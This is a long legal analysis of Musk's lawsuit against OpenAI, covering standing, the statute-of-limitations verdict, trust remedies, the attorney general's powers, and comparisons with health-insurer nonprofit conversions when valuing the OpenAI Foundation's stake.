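She also found that Musk could sue under the state's Corporations Code. That statute gives standing to a nonprofit's members, officers and directors, to anyone with a contractual or property interest in the charitable assets, and to anyone the attorney general authorizes.

OpenAI separately argued that Musk lacked the personal stake in the dispute that the federal Constitution requires of a plaintiff. It said he had given up that stake by paying through donor-advised funds and, at the beginning, through YC.org, a charity that received donations for OpenAI before OpenAI had its own tax exemption. It relied on a 2022 appeals court decision against Philip Pinkert, who had sued Charles Schwab over the fees on his donor-advised fund. Gonzalez Rogers found Musk's case different because Pinkert had kept no right to advise on fees, while Musk had a right to recommend where the money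 went and had used it to direct money to OpenAI. Musk was also suing the charity that received the gifts for breaking terms he said he had attached to them, whereas Pinkert had attached no terms to his.

### What Musk was told

In 2015 Altman asked Musk for $30 million over five years. Musk replied that they had to discuss governance first because he didn't want to fund something that might go in the wrong direction, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). He later gave about $38 million.

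When Musk refused in September 2017 to give more unless OpenAI stayed a nonprofit, Altman and Brockman both assured him that they wanted to keep that structure.

Brockman's private notes are the most damaging evidence against OpenAI. After a meeting with Musk on November 6, 2017, he wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit" and that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" (a b-corp is a for-profit company with a social mission). He thought it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him. The notes suggest that Brockman doubted the assurances as he gave them. They are weaker evidence of a settled plan, because OpenAI announced its for-profit subsidiary 16 months later and the nonprofit still controlled it.

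In March 2018, a few weeks after Musk left the board, Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered whether the big donors knew. He could not imagine that they had funded an open project so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back."

Musk heard about some of these plans. Altman sent him a draft term sheet for the subsidiary, OpenAI LP, in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019, and Musk answered neither. When press reports about the company appeared, Musk asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in it. In September 2020, shortly after Musk's last payment, OpenAI licensed its GPT-3 model exclusively to Microsoft. Musk wrote publicly that this seemed "like the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI.

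However, Altman had also told Musk that investors in the new company "should never expect a profit." Under the actual terms, the nonprofit would receive the excess returns only after investors had made more than $250 billion. The judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk those details or told him that OpenAI had moved nearly all its intellectual property out of the nonprofit.

### The claims that reached the jury

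Musk began with 26 claims. Judge Gonzalez Rogers split them into two phases in April 2025 and put the dispute over the donations first. In October 2025 Musk dropped his claim that OpenAI had broken an implied contract and chose to pursue unjust enrichment, the claim that OpenAI had unfairly kept a benefit at his expense. In January 2026 she dismissed two of his three remaining first-phase claims against Microsoft, leaving the claim that Microsoft had knowingly helped OpenAI breach its duties.

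In a court filing of April 10, 2026, OpenAI (2026) listed four claims against it for trial: breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, fraud and constructive fraud (a breach of a duty of trust that misleads someone, even without a deliberate lie). Five weeks later, the judge instructed the jury on only the first two and the claim against Microsoft, so the fraud claims were no longer in the case. Musk therefore no longer had to prove that he had reasonably relied on the assurances of 2017, which would have been awkward because he had testified that he began to suspect that year that he was "being swindled."

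His antitrust, unfair competition and false advertising claims remained for the second phase, as did OpenAI's counterclaims against him.

### The trial

The trial began in Oakland on April 27, 2026. Musk's lawyers described the purpose of his gifts more broadly than he had in earlier testimony, as the safe development of open-source AI for humanity's benefit. They argued that OpenAI had breached that purpose in its 2023 deal with Microsoft, which gave Microsoft more rights to OpenAI's technology and a larger share of its profits, while Brockman ended up with shares worth $30 billion.

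OpenAI argued that nobody had promised Musk that it would stay a nonprofit forever, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported, and that his gifts were for general support. The founders had discussed a for-profit company with him in 2017, and the evidence showed that they failed to agree partly over whether he would have "unilateral control" of it. He had also proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla. His own offers to create a for-profit structure make it hard for him to argue that one betrays his gifts, although he could reply that the others turned him down and then promised to keep the nonprofit.

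OpenAI also presented Musk as a competitor. He had started a for-profit AI company, xAI, and led the $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI's assets in 2025. OpenAI argued that his efforts to hire its employees for a rival business should bar him from relief, under a rule that a plaintiff must come to court with "clean hands." Evidence of bad motives could not prove that OpenAI had kept its promises, but it gave jurors a reason to doubt Musk's account of when he realized something was wrong, which mattered more than anything else he said.

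The trial included little about safety. According to Law360, Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped both sides from offering evidence on safety and did not let the lawyers answer jurors' questions about it. She said a federal court might one day hold a trial over AI damaging humanity, but "that is not this trial."

On May 18 the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously decided that both claims against OpenAI were filed too late. The claim against Microsoft failed with them. The jury was advisory, so the judge could have decided differently, but she accepted the verdict at once and dismissed the claims, saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it.

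The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the jurors did not get past the first question on the verdict form. So no judge or jury has decided whether Musk's gifts created a trust, whether OpenAI breached it, or whether OpenAI abandoned its mission. Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* reports that OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, accepted that the verdict left open whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission.

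Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. A party normally can't appeal until the trial court has resolved every claim, so his lawyer, Steven Molo, planned to ask for permission to appeal before the second phase. Swift (2026) reported on May 26, in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*, that Musk's team was preparing the appeal and a possible second phase on antitrust.

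DW reported that Gonzalez Rogers suggested an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact. Appeals judges rarely overturn a trial court's findings of fact, though they review questions of law afresh.

### How a time limit applies to a gradual change

A limitation period normally starts when the wrong is complete. Under the discovery rule, it starts later if the plaintiff had no reason to know about the wrong. Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans* explains how the judge told the jury to apply this rule. Musk sued OpenAI on August 5, 2024, and the period for breach of charitable trust was three years, so that claim was too late if he knew, or should have known, before August 5, 2021 that he could bring it. The period for unjust enrichment was two years, so the cutoff for that claim was August 5, 2022. Musk did not sue Microsoft until November 14, 2024, so the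 cutoff for his claim against it was November 14, 2021.

These dates are easy to apply to a single event, such as a director emptying a charity's bank account. OpenAI changed in steps over about eight years, and Musk argued that he therefore could not see the full extent of the change until 2023. He said Microsoft's investments in 2019 and 2021 were not a problem, and only the $10 billion deal of January 2023 showed him there had been a breach. IBTimes UK's *Jury Throws Out Musk's OpenAI Lawsuit in Under Two Hours* reported his testimony that he had waited because he believed Altman's reassurances, and that thinking someone might steal your car is different from having it stolen.

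Nobody can sue over a breach that has not happened. Suppose a donor gives a laboratory $20 million on the written condition that safety research remain its main work. The share of staff doing safety research falls by ten points a year, from 90% in 2021 to 40% in 2026, and the laboratory publishes the figure every year. A donor who sued in 2022 would have lost, since 80% of the staff still did safety research. The condition is arguably broken only in 2026, when the share first drops below half, and a three-year period for suing should run from then. The donor had no claim in 2023, although the laboratory might say that anyone could have seen the trend by then.

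Musk's earlier statements made this argument harder for him to use. In September 2020, almost a year before the earliest of the three dates, he wrote that OpenAI was doing the opposite of open and that a for-profit company had captured it. That is very close to saying that OpenAI had broken both of his alleged terms, open source and nonprofit status. According to PBS, Musk also said that he had read only the first page of some of the documents about OpenAI's plans. That might show that he did not know, but someone who has given $38 million can be expected to read a term sheet, and the question was also whether he should have known.

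Gradual change still puts donors in a difficult position. If Musk had sued in 2019, OpenAI would have replied that the nonprofit controlled the new company, that investors' returns were capped and that the mission came first. When he sued in 2024, it argued that the events of 2019 should have prompted him to sue. The two arguments are consistent, because Musk could have had reason to think he had a claim even if the claim was bad, but a donor who hears both may reasonably wonder when to sue.

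In *Aryeh v. Canon Business Solutions* (2013), a customer alleged that a copier company had overcharged him repeatedly for years. The California Supreme Court held that each overcharge could start its own limitation period, so he could sue over the recent ones even though he had long known about the practice. Musk sued 19 months after the January 2023 deal, so both of his claims against OpenAI would have been in time if a court treated that deal as a separate breach.

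This would be a question of law, so it would be a better basis for an appeal than the jury's view of what Musk knew, provided his lawyers raised it at trial. But a court could say that the 2023 deal only continued an arrangement OpenAI had set up in 2019, or that a series of investments is not much like a series of monthly bills. Even if Musk won the point, he could seek a remedy only for the 2023 deal and later breaches.

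### Whether time limits reward quiet wrongdoing

Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and complained that it would let people loot charities as long as they kept quiet for a few years (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Courts limit the time for suing because memories fade, documents disappear, and other people make plans on the assumption that a decision will stand. In the OpenAI case, witnesses in 2026 had to explain conversations from 2015 and 2017. By then Microsoft had invested $13 billion, and employees had accepted shares as part of their pay. A time limit also prevents a donor from waiting to see whether a project succeeds. OpenAI released ChatGPT more than two years after Musk's last payment. Without a limit, donors would have little reason to object to a failing laboratory's change of structure until the laboratory was worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

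The discovery rule also answers much of Musk's complaint, because the period does not start while the wrongdoers keep a breach secret. OpenAI announced its for-profit subsidiary on its website. The complaint is more convincing about partial disclosure, where a charity reveals enough to start the clock but not how serious the change is. Musk said OpenAI did this when it left out the size of the profit cap and the transfer of its intellectual property. In such cases, a court should ask whether the facts the donor had, or could easily have found, were enough to show a breach. The jury evidently thought Musk had enough information.

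A more basic problem is that when a donor waits too long to sue, the public may lose the chance to have a charitable purpose enforced, although it had no right to sue and did nothing wrong. A lender who waits too long loses its own money. This difference is a good reason to give more time to the official who represents the public.

### The attorney general's ten years

Section 12596 of California's Government Code gives the attorney general ten years after a claim arises to sue to enforce a charitable trust or recover charitable property. The table applies that period, and the three-year period for private claims of breach of charitable trust, to the main changes at OpenAI. It assumes that each change was a breach and that both periods started on the day it happened.

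| Step | Date | Three years end | Ten years end |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces its for-profit subsidiary | March 2019 | March 2022 | March 2029 |
| Microsoft invests $1 billion | July 2019 | July 2022 | July 2029 |
| OpenAI removes "open source" from its certificate | April 2020 | April 2023 | April 2030 |
| Microsoft invests $2 billion | March 2021 | March 2024 | March 2031 |
| Microsoft agrees to invest $10 billion | January 2023 | January 2026 | January 2033 |
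| OpenAI completes its recapitalization | October 2025 | October 2028 | October 2035 |

The three-year limit had expired for the first four steps by the time Musk sued in August 2024, and for the 2023 deal by December 2026. The attorney general still has time to sue over every step in the table, and an objector who is too late to sue can ask him to act.

The verdict against Musk does not prevent a suit by the attorney general, who was not a party to that case. The jury decided only what one donor knew and when. The attorney general can enforce the nonprofit's own stated purposes, so he would not have to prove that Musk or anyone else attached terms to a gift. But he would have to show that OpenAI had departed from those purposes, which are broad.

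Rob Bonta, who negotiated the terms of the recapitalization, is unlikely to challenge it unless OpenAI breaks those terms. But Californians elect an attorney general every four years, and a successor might decide to challenge the earlier steps, to the extent that the state's 2025 agreement allows. The most important of those steps may be the transfer of the nonprofit's staff and nearly all its intellectual property to the new company. If most of that transfer took place in 2019, the time to challenge it will run out in 2029.

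## What a court can recover

If someone with standing sues in time and proves that a laboratory breached a charitable trust, the court has broad powers over the trust property and the people who manage it. These powers work well on money, land and shares, but much of an AI laboratory's value depends on its staff, whom a court cannot transfer.

### Remedies for a breach

FindLaw's *California Code, Probate Code* lists the remedies for breach of trust. These matter most for a laboratory:

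- An injunction orders someone to do something or to stop doing it. A court could order a laboratory to resume the outside testing it had promised its donors.
- Removal takes a trustee out of office. The court can also appoint a receiver to take charge of the property.
- Restitution makes a trustee repay the trust.
- A constructive trust treats whoever now has the property as holding it for the original trust, and requires them to hand it over. They need never have agreed to be a trustee.

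Florida's trust code, published by the Florida Senate, has a similar list.

The Probate Code gives three ways to calculate what a trustee owes. Suppose a trustee takes a patent worth $5 million and earns $40 million by licensing it, when the trust could have earned $12 million from it. The trustee would owe $5 million based on the trust's loss, $40 million based on the trustee's profit, or $12 million based on the profit the trust missed. The court chooses the measure that suits the circumstances, and it may excuse a trustee who acted reasonably and in good faith.

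### Tracing property into other hands

A trustee has often sold the property or mixed it with something else by the time anyone sues. Tracing means showing that what someone holds now is the trust's property or was bought with it.

Suppose a director takes $2 million from a charity, adds $6 million of their own and buys shares that are now worth $80 million. The charity's money paid for a quarter of the shares, so the charity can claim that quarter, worth $20 million. If the shares had fallen to $4 million, the charity could instead ask for a lien, which would entitle it to its $2 million before the director received anything.

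Tracing normally stops at a buyer who paid in good faith without knowing about the breach. If the director sells the charity's computer chips for $3 million to a company that knows nothing about the charity, the company keeps the chips and the charity can claim the $3 million. If the director gives the chips to a friend, the charity can take them back, because the friend paid nothing. Under the Probate Code, a buyer does not have to ask whether the trustee is acting properly. The West Virginia Legislature's *Protection of person dealing with trustee* sets out much the same rule.

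This rule is less of a problem for churches, because a buyer who checks the land records will usually see any trust written into the deed. No public register lists the terms on which donors gave money to an AI laboratory.

### What OpenAI moved in 2019

After OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it moved "substantially all" of the intellectual property developed at the nonprofit, and all of its employees, into the new company. Only the intellectual property could be trust property, because the employees were free to refuse the new jobs. The subsidiary could not claim to be an innocent buyer, because the nonprofit controlled it and the same people ran both. If a trust covered that intellectual property, a court could have followed it into the subsidiary in 2019 without much difficulty.

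Recovering the assets would be much harder now. OpenAI publicly released the full version of GPT-2, its best-known language model at the time, in November 2019, so recovering it would be worth almost nothing. The company built its later models with Microsoft's money and computers, and mostly with people it hired afterwards. At the trial, an OpenAI employee estimated that the company had 50 or 60 staff in early 2018, according to Local News Matters. By late 2023 it had about 770.

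Musk's own donations are even harder to follow. About a third paid for office rent, which the landlord earned. Louis Dudney, an accountant who testified for OpenAI, traced the donations and said all of them had gone toward the nonprofit's mission. That is a good answer to a claim that OpenAI misspent the money, but it doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI later moved the research the money had paid for.

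Instead of searching for old code, a court could give the charity a share of the company, but it would have to decide how large. Musk gave about 29% of the $133.2 million in donations that OpenAI reported from 2016 to 2020. Including the $13 billion that Microsoft agreed to invest, his part is about 0.3%. That is probably too low, because early investors usually get a larger share per dollar than later ones for taking more risk.

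Musk's expert, the economist Paul Wazzan, attributed between 50% and 75% of OpenAI's value to Musk. Wazzan considered Musk's share of the early funding, the stake the founders proposed for him in 2017, his stake in xAI, and his nonfinancial contributions. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the jury to hear this estimate, but she said the issue was whether the method was reliable enough, not whether she agreed with it. Musk's stake in xAI seems a particularly weak measure of his gift to a charity, because a founder's stake in a company he started and funded for profit is little evidence of what a donor contributed elsewhere.

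The profit the nonprofit missed is no easier to estimate. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Microsoft and other backers would not simply donate billions. If the nonprofit had kept all of its intellectual property and never created a business, that property might have been worth very little.

### What Microsoft knew

Microsoft was the largest outside investor, so its knowledge would affect how much a court could recover. Musk's claim against Microsoft required evidence that it had "actual knowledge" of the specific wrong, not just a vague suspicion, although a jury could infer that knowledge from circumstantial evidence.

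The January 2026 order in *Musk v. Altman* quotes several internal documents. A Microsoft slide deck from August 2016 described OpenAI as a nonprofit and named Musk as a founder. In March 2018, 16 months before Microsoft's first investment, Kevin Scott asked whether the big donors knew of OpenAI's commercial plans. Notes from an October 2020 meeting of Microsoft executives record a wish not "to get caught up in something" because "we are effectively owning," apparently referring to OpenAI. According to the notes, Satya Nadella, the chief executive, also said Microsoft needed to think through Musk's perspective on "closed openai."

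Microsoft had evidence in its favor. OpenAI stated in the 2019, 2021 and 2023 agreements that it was not breaching any obligation to a third party. No witness had testified to telling Microsoft about duties to Musk, and Microsoft's executives told the jury that their checks before investing had found no agreement with him about a for-profit subsidiary.

The judge decided that a jury should hear the claim. The documents show that Microsoft knew OpenAI was a charity and guessed that some donors might object, but that doesn't establish that it knew the donors had attached binding terms. The case against Microsoft is stronger for the later deals, because by 2021 Musk had complained in public that OpenAI was no longer open, and Microsoft's executives had discussed him. A court could therefore have protected the 2019 investment but not the later ones.

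If Musk had proved the claim, he would not have needed to trace any particular asset to Microsoft. Under a 2014 California decision, investors who knowingly help company founders breach their duties may have to give up their profit on the stock they bought, a remedy called disgorgement. The sums could be large, because Microsoft's original terms entitled it to as much as $20 billion on the first $1 billion it invested.

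### What Musk asked for

In January 2026 Musk asked for $65.5 billion to $109.4 billion from OpenAI and $13.3 billion to $25.1 billion from Microsoft, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *The Trial of the Century* (2026). The total was roughly 2,000 to 3,500 times what he had donated. This was an odd remedy for a breach of charitable trust, because the OpenAI part would have gone from the nonprofit to Musk. The nonprofit was the only OpenAI defendant whose gains Wazzan, Musk's expert, had calculated.

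Three weeks before the trial, Musk (2026), in *Plaintiff’s Amended Notice of Remedies*, gave up any money for himself. He now wanted the court to:

- order the nonprofit and the company to honor OpenAI's founding commitments to safety and open research;
- remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, and both Altman and Brockman from their jobs at the company;
- make Altman and Brockman give the charity any shares or other personal profits they had gained from the business;
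- return everyone else's improper gains, including Microsoft's, to the charity;
- undo the conversion and make OpenAI an ordinary nonprofit again.

This version fits trust law much better, since enforcing a charitable trust is meant to restore the charity. OpenAI objected that the request came too late and that Musk had not identified which assets he wanted back or from which transactions. It also said he was now suing on the nonprofit's behalf, which the judge had already ruled he could not do.

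OpenAI also had a good argument against removing Altman from the board. California law lets directors, a sufficient number of members, or the attorney general ask a court to remove a nonprofit's director, and Musk was none of these. The attorney general had brought both removal cases Musk cited.

OpenAI argued that the proposed injunction would require the court to supervise its product releases and fundraising indefinitely. Courts can appoint someone to do this, and Musk's lawyers pointed to the independent overseer who monitored the J. Paul Getty Trust after financial misconduct by its head. The injunction's vague wording was the bigger problem. Federal rules require an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what people must do or avoid. "Submit each model to outside testers before release" would meet that standard, but "develop AI safety-first" probably would not.

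Undoing the recapitalization would have been hardest. Under FindLaw's *California Code, Corporations Code*, a court in this kind of case can cancel a contract only if everyone who signed it is a party to the lawsuit, none of them gave value in good faith without actual notice of the trust restriction, and canceling it is fair. Employees and investors other than Microsoft held 47% of the company after the recapitalization, and most of them were not defendants. Musk could have argued that these limits did not apply to his claim under general trust law, but a judge would still have been reluctant to take shares from thousands of people who had no chance to defend them.

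Gonzalez Rogers never ruled on most of this. She had scheduled the remedies hearings to begin the day the jury started deliberating, and the verdict that Musk had sued too late made them unnecessary.

### A church building and a laboratory's assets

When a court awards a church building to one side of a dispute, the winners can replace the minister and hold a service the following Sunday. The building is just as useful without the losing side. An AI laboratory's assets vary in how easily a court can transfer them and in how much they are worth afterwards. Its models, for example, consist largely of weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

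| Asset | What a court can do | What limits the value |
|---|---|---|
| Church building | Transfer the deed | The winners need enough members to maintain it |
| Model weights | Order the holder to hand over the files and delete other copies | Newer models overtake them, and nobody can recall published copies |
| Shares | Transfer them to the charity | The price may collapse if staff or customers leave |
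| Computing contracts | Stop or cancel them, within legal limits | The charity would need to find another supplier and pay for it |
| Know-how | Stop people from using trade secrets | Employees keep their general skills |
| Staff | Remove leaders from their posts | Everyone else may resign |

Even trade secret protection is limited. Musk's xAI sued OpenAI over a departed engineer, Xuechen Li, but a San Francisco judge found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to steal secrets, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Hiring a competitor's researchers is normally lawful. California generally refuses to enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor, and courts do not order people to keep working for an employer.

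### When the staff leave

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft offered jobs to both and to any colleagues who followed, and more than 700 of the roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Altman returned as CEO within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

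The directors already had the legal control that an objector might hope to win in court. They could replace the company's managers, and the company still owned its models and code. But they could not make the staff stay, and the staff could have continued much of their work at Microsoft, which had broad rights to OpenAI's technology. Nobody knows how many would have left, because they got what they wanted first.

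If a court had removed Altman and Brockman in 2026, it would have taken the same risk. Turning OpenAI back into an ordinary nonprofit would have increased that risk, because the employees would have lost their shares. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, testified that his shares were worth more than $10 million. A judge who wanted to help the charity might therefore do better to give it some of Brockman's shares and leave the company running, so that the charity would own more of a business that still had its researchers.

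Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020 with several colleagues who disagreed with its direction, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. They took none of OpenAI's money, models or code, but they knew how to build large language models and could recruit others who did. Anthropic raised $124 million from investors that year, almost as much as OpenAI had received in donations in five years, and became one of OpenAI's main competitors.

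A lawsuit could not have given them this. As employees, they had no claim to the nonprofit's property. Even if they had persuaded the attorney general to sue and he had won, the court would have returned the assets to OpenAI's nonprofit or sent them to a similar charity, not to a new company.

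## What a nonprofit is owed when it converts

Conversion law is meant to protect charitable property before it is misused, whereas a lawsuit tries to recover it afterward. A charity may sell its business to a for-profit company or turn it into one, but the charity must receive fair value and keep that value devoted to its original purpose or a similar one. For hospitals, Consumer Reports (2013) describes fair value as the full market value of the assets minus the debts that the sale pays off. If a nonprofit hospital is worth $120 million and owes $20 million, its lenders get $20 million and a charity, usually a new foundation, gets $100 million to spend on health.

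The price is hard to set because a charity has no share price. Its managers may also gain from a low price if they want to buy the business or work for the buyer. An article in The American Prospect by a campaigner at Consumers Union argues that regulators should value the organization as a business, including its name, contracts and customers, not just its buildings and equipment. Most experience with these conversions comes from American health insurers, which began converting in large numbers in the 1980s.

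### Health plans sold below their value

FHP was a nonprofit health plan in Fountain Valley, California. In 1985 its founder and 17 other executives offered $36 million for it, while a competitor, Maxicare, offered $50 million in cash. *Judge OKs FHP's Buy-Out Plan, Thwarting Maxicare* (Los Angeles Times, 1985) reported that a judge let the executives go ahead. They eventually paid $38.6 million to a charitable foundation. Less than a year later, FHP sold shares to the public at a price that valued the company at $150 million, and its executives held 76% of the shares, according to *Critics Oppose Health Net's For-Profit Plan* (Los Angeles Times).

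After the state's Department of Corporations approved the price, the attorney general sued for another $80 million. A judge ruled that the attorney general had no jurisdiction because the legislature had put the department in charge of health plans (Los Angeles Times' *Judge Rules State Can’t Force FHP Officers to Make Larger Donation*). The case ended without a ruling on whether the price was fair.

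A higher price a year later is imperfect evidence of undervaluation, because the market may have risen or the new owners may have improved the business. Maxicare's bid is better evidence because it came before the sale. Inland Health Plan paid $562,000 to charity when it converted in 1985 and sold for $37.5 million the next year, a difference that market growth is unlikely to explain.

Regulators did better with Health Net, a larger California plan. In 1991 its managers said it was worth $104 million. After competitors started bidding, the charity received $300 million plus 80% of the shares in the new company. By 1996, according to The American Prospect, the resulting foundation had $800 million to $900 million. Shares protect a charity if the first valuation is too low, because it still owns part of the business when the real price becomes clear. They also expose it to losses if the business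 does badly.

### Blue Cross of California

In 1993 Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, moved about 90% of its assets into a new for-profit company, WellPoint, and kept 80% of the shares. Blue Cross called this a restructuring and argued that it did not have to endow a foundation because the nonprofit still existed and so had not converted. The state's Department of Corporations agreed at first.

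A state legislator, Phillip Isenberg, then sponsored a bill to make Blue Cross contribute to charity. Blue Cross avoided the bill by promising donations (Los Angeles Times, 1993) of at least $5 million a year for 20 years, or $100 million in all. Gary Mendoza, the new head of the department, thought this was far too little, according to Governing's *Stinging the Blues*. In 1994 Blue Cross proposed a charity with more than $2 billion (Los Angeles Times, 1994), but Blue Cross's old directors would have run it, and the charity's tax status would have allowed it to contribute to election campaigns.

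The department rejected those terms and required Blue Cross to dedicate its whole 80% stake to charity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Announces Recapitalization Plan* (1996). The department also hired independent consultants to value the company. Community Catalyst's *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004) reports that two new foundations received over $3.2 billion in cash and shares, about 32 times the earlier promise. One of them, The California Endowment, still has more than $3 billion.

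OpenAI's 2019 restructuring closely resembled Blue Cross of California's, because in both cases the nonprofit kept control of the company that received its assets. California officials eventually decided that Blue Cross owed the public the value of its stake, even though the nonprofit still existed. But Blue Cross, as a health insurer, needed a specialist regulator's approval, and no such regulator supervised AI laboratories.

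A fair price does not guarantee that the money will be spent on the nonprofit's original purpose. *The curious conversion of Empire Blue Cross* describes how the state of New York took the proceeds of the conversion and used some of them to repay political obligations. Virginia accepted $175 million from its Blue Cross plan to help fill a gap in the education budget.

### The sale that Maryland refused

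In November 2001 CareFirst, the nonprofit Blue Cross insurer for Maryland, Delaware and Washington, D.C., agreed to sell itself to WellPoint for $1.37 billion. The proceeds would have gone to health charities. Maryland's insurance commissioner, Steven Larsen, held 15 days of hearings and hired the investment firm Blackstone to check the price. Blackstone put the minimum fair value at $1.45 billion to $1.65 billion. Larsen rejected the sale in March 2003.

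The Maryland Insurance Administration (2003) explained why WellPoint's price for CareFirst was too low. CareFirst's board had not obtained its own valuation before inviting bids. Another bidder, Trigon, was willing to pay more but thought CareFirst cared more about seats on the merged company's board than about price, and nobody asked it to raise its offer. WellPoint bid less at first, then matched Trigon's opening price. The bank that told the board the price was fair stood to earn $13 million if the sale went through and about $750,000 if it did not. Executives were also negotiating large bonuses for themselves.

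Raising the price into Blackstone's range might not have solved the problem. Larsen regarded the range as a check on the sale, not a substitute for asking competing buyers for their best offers. He also found that the board had neglected CareFirst's mission of providing insurance at "minimum cost and expense," and that this alone was enough to refuse the sale.

WellPoint did not appeal (ThinkAdvisor's *WellPoint Gives Up on CareFirst Deal* (2003)). Maryland then passed a law that reaffirmed CareFirst's nonprofit mission and replaced 10 of its 12 Maryland directors, according to KFF Health News' *Judge Approves Agreement Allowing CareFirst To Continue To Use Blue Cross*.

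### What OpenAI's nonprofit received

OpenAI says the OpenAI Foundation's board had independent financial advice on the 26% stake and the warrant that the foundation received in October 2025. Delaware's attorney general hired analysts from the investment bank Moelis & Co., The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. But no public report sets out the valuation methods and the conflicts of interest, as Maryland's did, so outsiders can't easily judge how the parties arrived at 26%.

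At the end of 2025, the Foundation held a $167 billion interest in OpenAI, consisting of $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares. It had started that year with about $14 million, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes The New York Times. On paper, the Foundation was the largest charity in the United States.

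The OpenAI Foundation made about $41 million in grants in 2025, or 0.025% of that total. Most of this was probably a single $40.5 million round for community groups, meant to support AI literacy, civic life and economic opportunity, according to Fortune (2026). In the eight months to December 2026, the Foundation approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

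American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion for the OpenAI Foundation. That rule does not apply because, as Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, the foundation still qualifies as a public charity. The two California health foundations were expected to make at least $150 million in grants in their first year, nearly 5% of their assets.

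Not For Private Gain (2026), whose authors opposed the restructuring, criticizes the Foundation for spending slowly, especially since Altman expects AGI soon. The Foundation can answer that most of its wealth is shares in a private company, which it must sell before it can spend the money. That answer will weaken if OpenAI goes public. OpenAI filed confidentially to do so in June 2026 but has not settled the timing, according to Inside Philanthropy (2026).

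### Musk's bid and the price of control

Musk and other investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets in February 2025, and OpenAI's board rejected the offer. OpenAI was still planning to end the nonprofit's control of the business, and the bid suggested that a buyer would pay a great deal for that control. The bid was 62% of the $157 billion at which investors valued the whole company in October 2024, and 32% of the $300 billion at which they valued it in March 2025.

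Shares that carry control of a company are worth more than the same number of shares without it, because the controlling owner can choose the managers and the strategy. Blackstone added 20% to 30% for control when it compared CareFirst with insurers whose shares traded publicly. If the same percentages applied to OpenAI at $500 billion, control would be worth $100 billion to $150 billion. That is only a rough guide, because a regional insurer and an AI company have little in common.

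OpenAI's best argument is that the Foundation did not sell control, so nobody owed it a premium. But the boards of the Foundation and the company overlap almost completely, and Not For Private Gain questions whether the Foundation oversees the company independently. If the Foundation now controls the company only formally, it has given up something valuable without being paid.

The bid does not show that the board should have accepted it. The FHP court held that a converting nonprofit did not have to sell to the highest bidder, and OpenAI's nonprofit was not trying to sell itself. A charity whose purpose is to make AGI benefit everyone could reasonably refuse a high price from a competitor it did not trust with the technology. If the nonprofit later gives up control on other terms, it should still use the bid as evidence of value.

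### The old profit cap and the new shares

The Foundation also gave up its right to returns above investors' limits. Suppose the old structure gave investors the first $250 billion of total returns and the nonprofit the rest, and the new structure gives the nonprofit 25% of all returns, slightly less than the 26% it held at closing. If total returns are T, the two structures pay the nonprofit the same amount when T − $250 billion = 0.25T, or when T is about $333 billion.

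| Total returns | Nonprofit's part under the old cap | Nonprofit's part under the new structure |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $50 billion |
| $333 billion | $83 billion | $83 billion |
| $500 billion | $250 billion | $125 billion |
| $852 billion | $602 billion | $213 billion |

The last row uses the valuation from a 2026 funding round. On these assumptions, the new structure is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI does moderately well and much worse if it does extremely well. The original promise was mainly about extreme success, because the cap was meant to stop investors from keeping most of the wealth that AGI might create.

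However, the example leaves out several things that could change the result:

- **Later investors' caps.** Each new investor had a limit of their own, and the nonprofit had to wait until all of them had been paid. If the limits added up to $639 billion, the two structures would pay the same at $852 billion.
- **Rising redemption limits.** The limits could increase over time. For example, a $250 billion limit that grew by 20% a year would pass $639 billion in a little over five years.
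- **Dilution.** The Foundation's percentage falls when the company issues new shares to other people. At 20% instead of 25%, it would get $170 billion in the last row.
- **Timing.** The Foundation can sell ordinary shares before OpenAI has paid investors back. If the $602 billion arrived 15 years from now, it would be worth about $144 billion today at a discount rate of 10% a year.
- **Risk.** Under the old cap, the nonprofit got nothing unless returns passed the limit. Shares pay something in most outcomes.

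The example also ignores the warrant, which could narrow the gap if OpenAI does extremely well, so the figures do not prove that the Foundation received too little. But they show that a fair valuation had to estimate the likelihood of extreme success, and that the people who believed most strongly in AGI should have put the highest price on the old claim.

### When the money stays but control does not

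A conversion can pay fair value without staying faithful to the mission. California got more than $3 billion for health charities when its Blue Cross plan converted, but it lost a nonprofit insurer. The American Prospect reports that in 1995 the converted plan spent 73% of its revenue on health care, while Kaiser, which stayed nonprofit, spent 97%. The comparison is weak evidence of what conversion changed because the article does not give Blue Cross's figure from before it converted.

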